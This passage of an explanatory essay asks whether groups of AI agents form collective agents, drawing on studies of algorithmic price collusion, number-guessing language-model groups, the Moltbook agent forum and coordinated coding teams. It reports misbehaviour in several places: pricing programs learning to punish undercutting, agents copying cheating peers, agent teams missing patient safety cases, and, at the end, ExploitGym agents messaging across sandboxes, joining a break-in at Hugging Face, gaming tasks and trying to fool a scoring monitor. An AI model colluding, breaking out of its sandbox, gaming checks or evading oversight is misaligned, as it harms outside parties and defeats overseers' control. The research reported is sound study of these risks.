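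High prices alone would not show that the programs had learned to collude. In a 2008 experiment, Waltman and Kaymak found that programs also kept prices high when they had no memory and could not punish a rival for undercutting them. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn the best strategy. Crediting such a pair with a goal because its failure happened to be profitable would be a mistake.

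They therefore forced one of their own trained programs to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. In a summary quoted by Marginal Revolution's *AIs Quickly Learn to Collude* (2019), they add that bigger cuts brought bigger punishments.

An example shows why the threat of punishment works. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at high prices. One of them can earn 14 for a single round by undercutting the other, but will then earn 6 in each of the next three rounds before prices recover. It gains 4 now and loses

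4 × (δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + δ<sup>3</sup>)

later. If δ is 0.95, the later loss is worth 10.8, so the cut does not pay. If δ is 0.35, the loss is worth only 2.1, so it does.

The simulations broadly followed this logic. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit measure dropped from more than 0.8 to 0.16. When they removed the programs' memory, prices fell close to the competitive level. The high prices thus depended on the programs remembering what the other had done and giving enough weight to the future.

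### AI traders and language models

The programs in the 2020 experiment learned too slowly for most real firms, but newer ones can be much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested programs that could choose any price within a range and received data only on market prices and their own profits. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the punishments they had learned were severe enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable.

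Trading algorithms can also learn to collude. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Dou and colleagues (2025) on simulated traders that have private information about an asset's value. The traders react too weakly to that information, which keeps their profits above the competitive level and makes prices less informative for everyone else. Sometimes each trader holds back because others would punish it for trading more aggressively. This happens only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large. The traders may also hold back because they learn in the same way and so make the same mistake, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". This second kind of collusion persists even in efficient markets.

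Forcing one trader to suddenly trade more aggressively should show whether another has learned to punish deviations or merely shares its bias, which profits alone would not reveal. A trader that has learned to punish should respond, but there is no particular reason to expect a response from one that merely shares the bias.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which language models set prices in repeated markets. The experiments addressed two practical weaknesses of older pricing programs, which often needed long training and could be open to exploitation by competitors. A language model can start from written instructions instead of learning pricing from scratch, and it can move from one kind of market to another.

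Most experiments have paired agents that are identical or nearly so, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. Real firms may use different models, instructions and data. If two copies of a model both charge high prices, each might be responding to the other, or both might be responding to the same instructions. To find out which, an experimenter could pair each copy with a program whose prices she controls and see whether the copy punishes a price cut.

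Collusion of this kind is a problem for competition law, which usually targets explicit agreements between firms. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) warns that programs can produce results like those of a cartel without intending to keep prices high or understanding what collusion and punishment are. Customers pay too much with or without that intention, so a regulator may have good reason to act without deciding whether the programs have formed a group agent.

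### Two agents in equilibrium, or one?

The colluding pair is a much stronger candidate for agency than the falling market. An observer who knows nothing about how the programs work can describe the pair as wanting high joint profits and correctly predict that prices will be high and will eventually recover if somebody forces one of them down.

Different pairs of programs also reach high profits in different ways. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, both programs settled on the same fixed price in 28% of sessions and on two different fixed prices in 37%. Prices followed a two-round cycle in another 24% and a longer cycle in the remaining 12%. The average profit measure was about 0.85 or a little higher in the first three groups and 0.79 in the last. All of these patterns are ways of achieving the goal "high joint profits", but the comparison is between pairs and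 does not show any one pair switching to new means.

A defender of the group agent can add that the programs' separate desires for profit are not enough to predict what they will do. Economists have proved, in results known as folk theorems, that sufficiently patient firms can keep prices high by threatening to punish undercutting. But charging the competitive price in every round is also stable, because neither firm gains by changing its price alone. An observer who knew only that both programs were patient and wanted profit could not tell which outcome to expect without further information about the pair.

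A sceptic will answer that the missing information is just the two strategies. The programs are in a Nash equilibrium if each one's strategy is a best response to the other's, judged by its own profit rather than their joint profit. Anyone who has both tables of Q-values can work out every price the trained programs will charge, including the punishments. Even without the tables, the sceptic can predict that each program will charge a high price and punish the other for undercutting. That description is nearly as short as "the pair wants high joint profits", and it also predicts the price war. If we apply the target condition, as sceptics did to Ford, we attribute the prices to the two programs.

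In the same setting, both programs were playing a best response in only about half of the sessions. They were usually close, since on average a program could have increased its profits by only about 0.2% by switching to the best response. It is therefore more accurate to describe them as "two agents near an equilibrium", which still attributes no goal to the pair.

The price war also counts against treating the pair as one agent. If a company owned both products and wanted to maximise total profit, and an outsider forced it to sell one cheaply for a round, it would restore the old price in the next round. It would have no reason to punish itself by cutting the price of the other product. In the example above, three rounds of punishment reduce joint profits from 20 to 12 a round, a total loss of 24. A model that replaced the two programs with one profit-maximising player would wrongly predict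 an immediate recovery. In the terms of Jørgensen and colleagues, it would not be a causal abstraction that covers the forced cut.

So the forced price cut is evidence of collusion, but it undermines the claim that the pair is a single agent. Although the pair returns to high prices, it first does something an agent with the supposed goal would avoid.

A defender could object that real group agents also discipline their members even when doing so hurts the group. A company may sack a dishonest salesman even though it will lose his sales for a while. Besides, forcing one program to cut its price interferes with the supposed agent's internal workings, much like forcing the critic in an actor-critic program to give a false prediction.

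On this view, a fairer test would change the conditions the two programs face, for example by sharply raising one firm's costs. A company that owned both products would shift sales to the one that was cheaper to make, even if the other then earned almost nothing. That arrangement would be hard for two separate programs to sustain, because the one with the costlier product could probably earn more by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues report that collusion survives differences in cost, but this alone doesn't settle the matter, because both descriptions allow high prices. We would also need to know whether one program gives up profit it could have kept in order to increase their combined profit.

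Whether the programs adapt to a change also depends on when it happens. Once training ends and their tables are fixed, Calvano and colleagues' programs respond only to the last round's prices, so if costs rise, they will go on charging as before. If they are still learning, they may adapt, but then the candidate for agency is the pair together with its learning process, just as it was the thermostat together with its designers.

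A group can be an agent even if its members are in equilibrium. Everyone in a well-run company might find it best to do their own job as long as the others do theirs. But a company can also keep a loss-making department open because it helps the rest of the business, and compensate the department's staff for staying. It can adopt a new goal and reassign people to pursue it. Calvano and colleagues' programs can't share profits or decide anything except prices, so it is more accurate to call them two agents at or near an equilibrium. The case for a single agent would be stronger if a pair could divide its profits, agree on new plans and carry them out even when this left one member temporarily worse off. Language models that can send each other messages might be able to do this.

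## Language models guessing a number together

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten language models less information than Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, which could see each other's prices. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and aren't told how many others there are. The only feedback they all get after each round is that the total was too high or too low.

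### Why ten sensible guessers get stuck

In a plain summary, Riedl (2026) uses a target of 55 to show why the game is hard. Suppose ten agents each keep halving the remaining range, which is the best way to search for a number alone. They all guess 25, then 12, then 6, and the totals of 250, 120 and 60 are too high. They try 3, 4 and 5, and the totals are too low. No whole number lies between 5 and 6, so the group swings between 50 and 60. It could reach 55 if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but nobody can tell them who should guess which number.

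The game comes from research on people. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) tested 18 groups of 2 to 17 players, with targets between 51 and 100. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", groups of two or three took about 7 rounds on average, and groups of ten or more took about 12. A lone player using the best strategy would need fewer than 5 rounds.

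Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- In the plain condition, the prompt told each agent to start by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range and to follow the group feedback.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory of mind condition, after the psychologists' term for working out what others think.

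The plain prompt thus recommends the very strategy that gets identical agents stuck, while the third prompt asks for the cure.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Riedl used information decomposition to test whether these groups were more than collections of individuals. The method sorts the information that several sources provide about a target by which sources provide it. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a pair of eyes. You can see an object's colour with either eye closed, so that information is redundant. Some information about depth comes only from using both eyes together, so it is synergistic. An object at the far left may be visible only to the left eye, so that information is unique.

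The standard example of pure synergy is exclusive-or, which is how the two switches for a staircase light often work. The light is on when exactly one switch is up.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If all four rows are equally likely, finding out the position of one switch leaves the chance that the light is on at one half. Each switch alone therefore gives 0 bits about the light, but both together give 1 bit. In general, for sources X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> and a target Y,

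I(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>; Y) = redundant + unique<sub>1</sub> + unique<sub>2</sub> + synergistic,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about the target. What X<sub>1</sub> gives alone is the redundant part plus its unique part, and likewise for X<sub>2</sub>. For the staircase both sums are zero, so the whole bit is synergistic.

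Other cases are less clear-cut, because we can measure only three quantities (what each source gives alone and what they give together) but have four unknowns. Suppose a court finds a defendant liable only if p and q are both true, and each is true half the time, independently of the other. Then p and q each give 0.311 bits about the verdict alone, and 0.811 bits together. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two single amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses a different method on the same case and gets 0.311 bits of synergy.

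The result also depends on what we count as the parts. We could describe the staircase by the position of the first switch and by whether the two switches match. We could then tell from the second fact alone whether the light is on, so the synergy would disappear even though the wiring is the same. Mediano and colleagues accept this, since a measure of how a whole relates to its parts should change when the parts do.

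### From one round to the next

To study a group over time, we take its members' current states as the sources and its future as the target. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a row of random bits, whose parity is whether it contains an even or an odd number of ones. At each step, a new random row replaces the old one and has the same parity with, say, 90% probability. Knowing the current parity then gives 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. But if even one bit of the current row is missing, the others give no information about the next row.

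Riedl applied this idea to the guesses in three tests. The first takes each pair of agents and asks how much their current guesses jointly reveal about their next two guesses that neither reveals alone. The second concerns the group's error V, which is the total minus the target. The score is

I(V<sub>now</sub>; V<sub>next</sub>) − the sum over agents of I(guess<sub>now</sub>; V<sub>next</sub>).

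If the score is positive, the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate contributions added together. A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts information the agents share more than once. If ten agents always made the same guess and each guess gave 1 bit about the next error, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9. The third test measures how much information three agents together give about the next error, and whether that is more than the best pair among them gives.

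A positive score on the second test requires little coordination. For example, three agents might each toss a coin to decide whether to guess high or low. The total is too high if at least two guess high, and after hearing the feedback they move so that the next total falls on the other side of the target. The group's error then gives 1 bit of information about the next error, while each agent's guess gives 0.19 bits, so the score is 1 − (3 × 0.19) = 0.43. The agents have not thought about each other; the experimenter's program has added up the guesses and sent everyone the direction to move.

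Riedl therefore compared the groups with three baselines. The first shuffles guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys any lasting roles. The second shuffles the order of the rounds in blocks of two, which disrupts how the agents adapt to one another over longer stretches. Shuffling also helps correct for the short records, since estimates of information from few rounds tend to be too high. The third uses simulated agents that search by halving and never coordinate. They keep overshooting and undershooting the target unless it is divisible by the size of the group.

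### What the groups did

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group synergy above shuffled data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups that individually passed the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| Three agents predict it better than the best pair | Slightly | No | No |

The whole-group synergy is weak. Only about 3.5% of groups passed that test individually at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining all 600 groups, many of which lean slightly in the same direction. The median excess over shuffled data was 0.07 bits after Riedl removed steady trends from the guesses, and 0.11 bits after Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of the simulated searchers. The second figure better addresses the worry about coin-tossers.

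The pair test is more sensitive to the method. Riedl normally sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. With three categories and steady trends removed, synergy appeared in the plain and persona groups but not in those told to think about others. When Riedl subtracted the simulated searchers' behaviour, synergy appeared only in the groups told to think about others. Riedl regards this as the stricter test, and it does come closer to what we want to know, but each result is weak evidence because the groups that show synergy change with the correction.

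The third prompt had a much clearer effect on stability. In groups given that prompt, three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error, while in the other groups they helped no more than shuffled guesses did. Riedl divides the information from the three agents by the uncertainty of the group's error and calls the result Total Stability. The agents given the third prompt also settled into more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. Riedl and Rosas say the prompt moves groups from a chaotic regime to one in which their behaviour settles.

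But Total Stability measures all the information three agents carry, including what they share. Since three agents predicted no better than the best pair, Riedl concludes that the stability comes from pairwise alignment and makes the group "robust but informationally redundant". The instruction to think about others evidently made groups more orderly, but it is much less clear that it gave them more synergy.

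It did not make them significantly more successful either. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl measured both over only the first ten rounds, because a group that keeps failing has more time to develop elaborate patterns.

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" differently, to mean that a group outperforms a single agent with the same computing budget. Riedl does not claim that the number-guessing groups would pass this test, and they would probably fail it badly, since one agent could find the number alone in a few guesses.

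### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition. Three of them solved the task fairly often:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14% in any condition. Qwen3 groups showed synergy but no sign of stability. When a Qwen3 agent was told that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, it tended to look for a whole number in between and reread the instructions, without concluding that the other agents had moved. Riedl had to tell it to repeat its last guess if it was going in circles. All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may not share their weaknesses.

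In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared language models with Roberts and Goldstone's human players. In games that gave the size of the error as well as its direction, human groups corrected on average about 77% of the error in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139% and overshot. People in large groups also learned to leave their guesses unchanged, and 19% of them did so throughout a game with numerical feedback, which no model ever did. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but did not help.

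### What a claim of emergence requires

Riedl and Rosas complain that AI researchers speak of emergence whenever a model develops an ability they can't trace to its components, a team outperforms its members, or a person and an AI system succeed where each would fail alone. Without a common measure, nobody can compare these claims or show that one is false. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

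This improves on saying that a group is more than the sum of its parts, because researchers can now test the claim and find it false. But Riedl and Rosas say that the theory leaves researchers to decide what the parts are, what they should predict, how far ahead, and how to measure redundancy. They recommend stating each choice and trying at least one alternative. They also warn that synergy in observed data may not survive intervention. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiments show that the prompts changed the groups' behaviour, but not that the synergy caused anything.

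### From synergy to goals

The staircase light has one bit of synergy but no goals. The row of bits that keeps its parity has synergy over time, which Rosas and colleagues compare to a "statistical ghost", but staying even is not its goal. They also found that the gliding patterns in Conway's Game of Life pass the whole-group test, as do simulated flocks in which each bird keeps a moderate distance from its neighbours. Riedl notes that synergy can arise in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition. But Riedl also describes the groups in the third condition as goal-directed units, and measures of synergy alone cannot support that description.

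Synergy only partly answers the redundancy challenge. It rules out predicting the group's future by consulting its members one at a time and adding up what each reveals, but not by consulting them all together. Rosas and colleagues require that a group-level feature add nothing once we know the complete state of the parts. The group's error meets this requirement trivially, because anyone who knows the target and all ten guesses can work it out. A sceptic can therefore still ask what the group's attitudes add to a full description of the members.

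A group might also be an agent even if it has very little synergy. If every member of a lifeguard club has a copy of tomorrow's rota, any one copy predicts which beaches the club will patrol. The other copies are redundant, but it would be strange to deny that the club is an agent for that reason. Ten AI agents working from the same written plan could have equally redundant information and still pursue the plan together. A researcher who looked only for synergy might not recognise them as a collective agent.

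### Separating the group's goal from its members' goals

Every agent is prompted to help the group reach the mystery number, so reaching it may show only that ten agents with the same goal sometimes achieve it. In *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2023) suggest that roles form when each member works toward a shared goal by complementing what it expects the others to do. This explains the roles without assuming that the group has any goal beyond those of its members.

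An even simpler explanation fit the human results well. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players who moved in the direction of the feedback and kept their step size the same, except that they sometimes reduced it after the feedback switched between "too high" and "too low". These simulated groups needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for the human groups, a difference well within chance. Each simulated player used only its own last step and the latest feedback.

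Maini and colleagues intervened on the members themselves by training a Qwen model to keep its previous guess more often. They saved versions that ranged from almost always changing their guess to almost never changing it. Groups of models in the middle of this range often solved the most games. That makes sense, because the total swings widely if every member changes its guess and stays the same if none does. The experiment shows that one habit of the members affects whether the group succeeds, but the explanation again refers only to the members.

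An experimenter could first check whether the coordination is related to the target. She could secretly give one group the feedback from another group's game, so that its guesses no longer affect the feedback it receives, and let it play long enough to adjust. This is like handing out cheese regardless of where the mouse goes. If the same roles and synergy still appeared, they would be a by-product of ten models responding to a common signal.

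She could also disable whichever agent has been making the corrections. Suppose nine agents have settled on their guesses and a tenth makes small adjustments. She replaces the tenth with a program that repeats its last guess, then raises the target by three. If one of the nine takes over the corrections, the group has found a new means to the same end, much as the honeybee swarm chose another box when researchers spoiled its favourite. But Roberts and Goldstone's simulated players would also start changing their guesses after the feedback "too low". She should therefore run the same test on them, and credit the group with a goal only if doing so helps her predict how the two will differ. For example, one agent might take over the corrections, whereas the simulated players might all change their guesses at once and overshoot.

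Another check compares the group with a single player who controls all ten numbers, as Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test would suggest. After learning that 50 is too low and 60 is too high, such a player would try only totals above 50 and below 60. Anyone with the records of Riedl's games could count how often the groups went outside that range. A group that keeps swinging between 50 and 60 fails this check, even though each member responds sensibly to the feedback.

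A group might pass all these tests only because its ten members each have the same goal. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to remove the target from the members' instructions, for example by rewarding each agent only for keeping its own guess low. If the total still reached the target, and returned to it after the experimenter replaced some of the agents, individual goals of reaching it would no longer explain the result. To reach the target, the group would need some way to get its members to contribute more than they otherwise would, such as messages, payments or a rule for sharing out the total. Riedl's agents have none of these, so their total would probably fall.

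## Bots on a shared forum and AI teams with a coordinator

Riedl's number-guessing agents could not send one another messages. Agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, do little besides post, comment and vote, and nobody gives them a joint task. If conversation were enough to turn many agents into a single agent, we should see some sign of it there.

### Do agents on Moltbook influence one another?

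Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents on the forum Moltbook pick up the group's habits, as people in groups tend to. After an agent commented on a post, its own posts were, on average, no closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones had been. Votes had no visible effect on content either, since agents' next posts resembled their popular posts no more than their unpopular ones. The most influential agents changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the forum who its influential users were, the agents disagreed and often relied on invented references.

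*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more influence than the first study did. Agents posted more often after receiving many upvotes and converged on the customs of particular communities, and early hostile posts in a thread made later replies more hostile. Some of this is compatible with that study. An agent that replies to a hostile thread has just read it, so it can reply with hostility without carrying anything over to its next post.

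The convergence on local customs is harder to reconcile with agents that never adapt, but *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The study covered 42 of Moltbook's topical forums over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight, but the agents who stayed longest did not grow more alike in any of the 12. Newcomers tended to choose forums that already suited them. On a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning, their first posts scored 0.47 for similarity to the forum they chose and 0.34 for similarity to a random one. Agents who fitted in also stayed slightly longer. A forum can therefore develop a recognisable style without any member changing how it writes, and we need not suppose that the forum is trying to preserve its identity.

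### Checklists and human operators

Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of the platform's instruction files to find six changes, and compared what agents did before and after each one. Around 1 March, a new checklist included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Every posting example in the files used the forum called "general", which held 63% of all posts. The comparisons are rough because much else was changing on the platform, but they suggest that one company's instruction files explain much of what the agents did together.

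Zerhoudi and colleagues also found little sustained conversation. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms, and 91% of authors never commented in their own threads. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 93% had become inactive before the 40-day study ended. A population with this much turnover could keep a shared aim only if newcomers adopted it.

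One aim, promoting cryptocurrency, did seem to survive interference. In mid-February the platform banned cryptocurrency promotion in "general", and such posts fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. Later that month the platform introduced a verification puzzle and relaxed its rules on following other agents. Cryptocurrency posts then rose to 53% of all posts on the forum, a larger share than before the ban. This recovery gives us no reason to attribute the aim to Moltbook as a whole, even though it looks like counterfactual robustness. Each promoter had its own reason to keep trying, just as each of Searle's runners wanted to stay dry.

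Human operators account for some of the rest. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that they write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some also prompt their agents directly, and if an operator dictates everything an agent posts, the operator is the one choosing what to say.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect direct human prompting from the timing of posts. The measure was the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Moltbook had made headlines when agents founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity, but Li found that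 no viral episode began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li also found that four accounts with closely coordinated timing wrote 32% of all comments.

The 55% is probably too high. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that agents post irregularly for many reasons, such as a laptop shutting down or an owner running out of computing credit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents were irregular, yet they typically acted every few minutes or faster, which indicates automation. An agent with perfectly regular timing may still be following its owner's written instructions exactly.

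### Nine copies choose the same server

Copies of one model tend to act alike even without operators or a shared checklist. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of nine agents one job and a last chance to send it to a server. Server A could handle six jobs and server B two. The agents all read the same prompt, which included a record showing that A had just come back into service, and none could see what the others chose. In all 24 groups of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose A, so each group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight.

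The agents' requests had a common cause, the same model reading the same prompt, which predicts their agreement on A without any group decision. Someone who saw only the requests might still conclude that the group had settled on A. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often a model chose each server under a given prompt, then made predictions by assuming that the agents chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predicted average differed from the observed one by a mean of only 0.06 jobs.

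Bayes' rule shows how little the agreement tells us. It says that

odds after = odds before × P(agreement | group agent) / P(agreement | separate copies),

where the odds are those of a group agent against separate copies. Suppose each copy chooses A with probability 0.99. Nine copies that never interact will all choose A with probability 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 91% of the time. Even if a group agent would always be unanimous, seeing unanimity multiplies the odds by only 1/0.91, or 1.1. If each member were equally likely to choose A or B, all nine would choose A by chance once in 512 times, and the same observation would multiply the odds by 512. Agreement is strong evidence only when we would otherwise expect disagreement, and even then the members may simply have talked to each other.

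A common cause can also produce what looks like a division of labour. Ezaki and colleagues showed each agent a random number without saying what it was for. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the servers completed 7.25 jobs on average when the nine numbers differed, 6.00 when there were no numbers, and 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number. Server A received almost the same overall share of requests whether the numbers were different or shared. The model evidently used the number to choose a server, so copies with different numbers spread out. No agent knew what the others had seen, and none had the goal of using both servers well.

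An experimenter can separate influence from a common cause by varying what one agent learns about another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised test in which agents had an honest, cheating or silent peer. Among agents running on DeepSeek, 78% cheated when the peer was silent, 98% after a message from a cheating peer and 45% after a message from an honest one. GPT-5.6 Sol agents cheated nearly every time whatever the peer did, and two Claude models never cheated. A forum full of GPT-5.6 Sol agents could therefore look like a conspiracy even if its members had no effect on one another. The DeepSeek agents did respond to their peers, but agents can pick up habits from one another without the group having a goal.

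### A project manager and eight coders

If a common model explained everything a group does, a team of copies should behave like a single copy. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that it often does not. In one of their tasks, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000. That was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating even 27 patients costs

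(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 with two less capable models.

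Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group tend to leave a problem to somebody else. Each coder had one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When a coder noticed missed cases, it sometimes treated them as outside its assignment.

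The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the plain team remained after allowing for those three behaviours. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, pooled across models:

| Arrangement | Advantage over the plain team | Advantage remaining |
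|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document alone helped modestly and inconsistently, and it did not lead to more testing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own parts. Only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single-agent level, while peer review and a group chat did not.

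The explanation fits two other tasks less well. In the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility clearly accounted for part of the gap with only one model. In the third, writing consulting proposals, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's.

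An interpreter could describe the sepsis team as one agent that cares less about patients than its members do. This fits the scores, but it gives her no reason to expect that putting one coder in charge of safety would help more than making everyone responsible. Telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility did not reliably close the gap. She would predict better by asking who had the job of checking the whole program.

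### One agent for everyone, or one each

Unlike the coders, who had a common assignment, the agents studied in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user but had to share something. The paper compares teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent acting for all the users. In one setting, researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

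The single agent also had more information, because it read every user's request. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) warns that comparisons like this often confuse better coordination with better information. But missing information was not the whole problem. In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a full clinic, and the facts about some patients arrived over several calls. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed one of those patients, the agent handling the case had all the facts.

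A team that performs worse than a single agent may still be an agent itself. A badly run company, for example, might do worse than one capable person working alone but still have goals of its own.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead to the groups sharing a computing budget. In some versions only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of team did better than leaderless ones at every size. When told to put the most valuable work first, they even beat the single agent with four or eight users.

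A lead was much less useful for group bookings and food orders, where agents often paid before reading a message about what someone wanted. When the researchers reran episodes that Opus 5 teams had failed, 45% succeeded with no changes, 47% when only a lead could pay, and 73% when agents had to read their messages before paying.

### Is the team an agent or the coordinator's instrument?

A coordinator can make a team easier to predict from the intentional stance, because the members' actions then fit one plan. But under the target condition, we may be predicting only the coordinator. The sepsis results strengthen this worry. A team with a safety lead behaves more like a single agent partly because one agent checks and repairs everything.

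One way to test whether the team is an agent in its own right is to change the coordinator's goal without telling the others. Suppose the project manager's only goal is now to keep costs down. If the coders carry out its new instructions, the team is its instrument, much as a group under a dictator has no attitudes of its own. If the safety lead refuses to release the program, the manager's goal no longer predicts what the team does. A sceptic could then say that the safety lead is the real agent, so the experimenter should change the lead's goal too and see whether the manager or the coders resist. The case for a group agent is stronger if no member can redirect the team alone.

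The experimenter could also remove the coordinator halfway through. A team with a goal of its own should then divide up the coordinator's work or choose a replacement, while a team that is only the coordinator's instrument should fail once its instructions run out.

If the coordinator merely changed its plan after hearing from the members, that would be weaker evidence, because it could still be using them as instruments. A doctor likewise changes a treatment after reading a thermometer.

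Some teams may not need a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues had four agents try to get software fixes approved before a deadline that left too little time for all of them. Leaderless Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value. When every agent had the release manager's list of priorities, they did about as well as teams with both the list and a lead, which reached 97%. The leaderless teams had no coordinator whose instrument they could be. However, a shared list is also a common cause, like Moltbook's checklist, and agents could follow it without the team having any goal beyond theirs.

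An experimenter could put a mistake in the list, for example by ranking a fix last when all the others depend on it. Agents that merely share instructions should follow the list and fail together. If the team has a goal of its own, at least one agent should notice the problem, get the list changed and persuade the others to work from the new version, even if their own users' fixes have to wait.

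## AI agents that organised themselves on a message board in 2026

In those experiments, researchers gave the teams coordinators and priority lists. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents developed roles and rules of their own, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

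OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and sandbox, but the sandboxes shared a software service, and agents discovered they could leave messages on it. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

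### Owners, vetoes and volunteers

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours they worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check.

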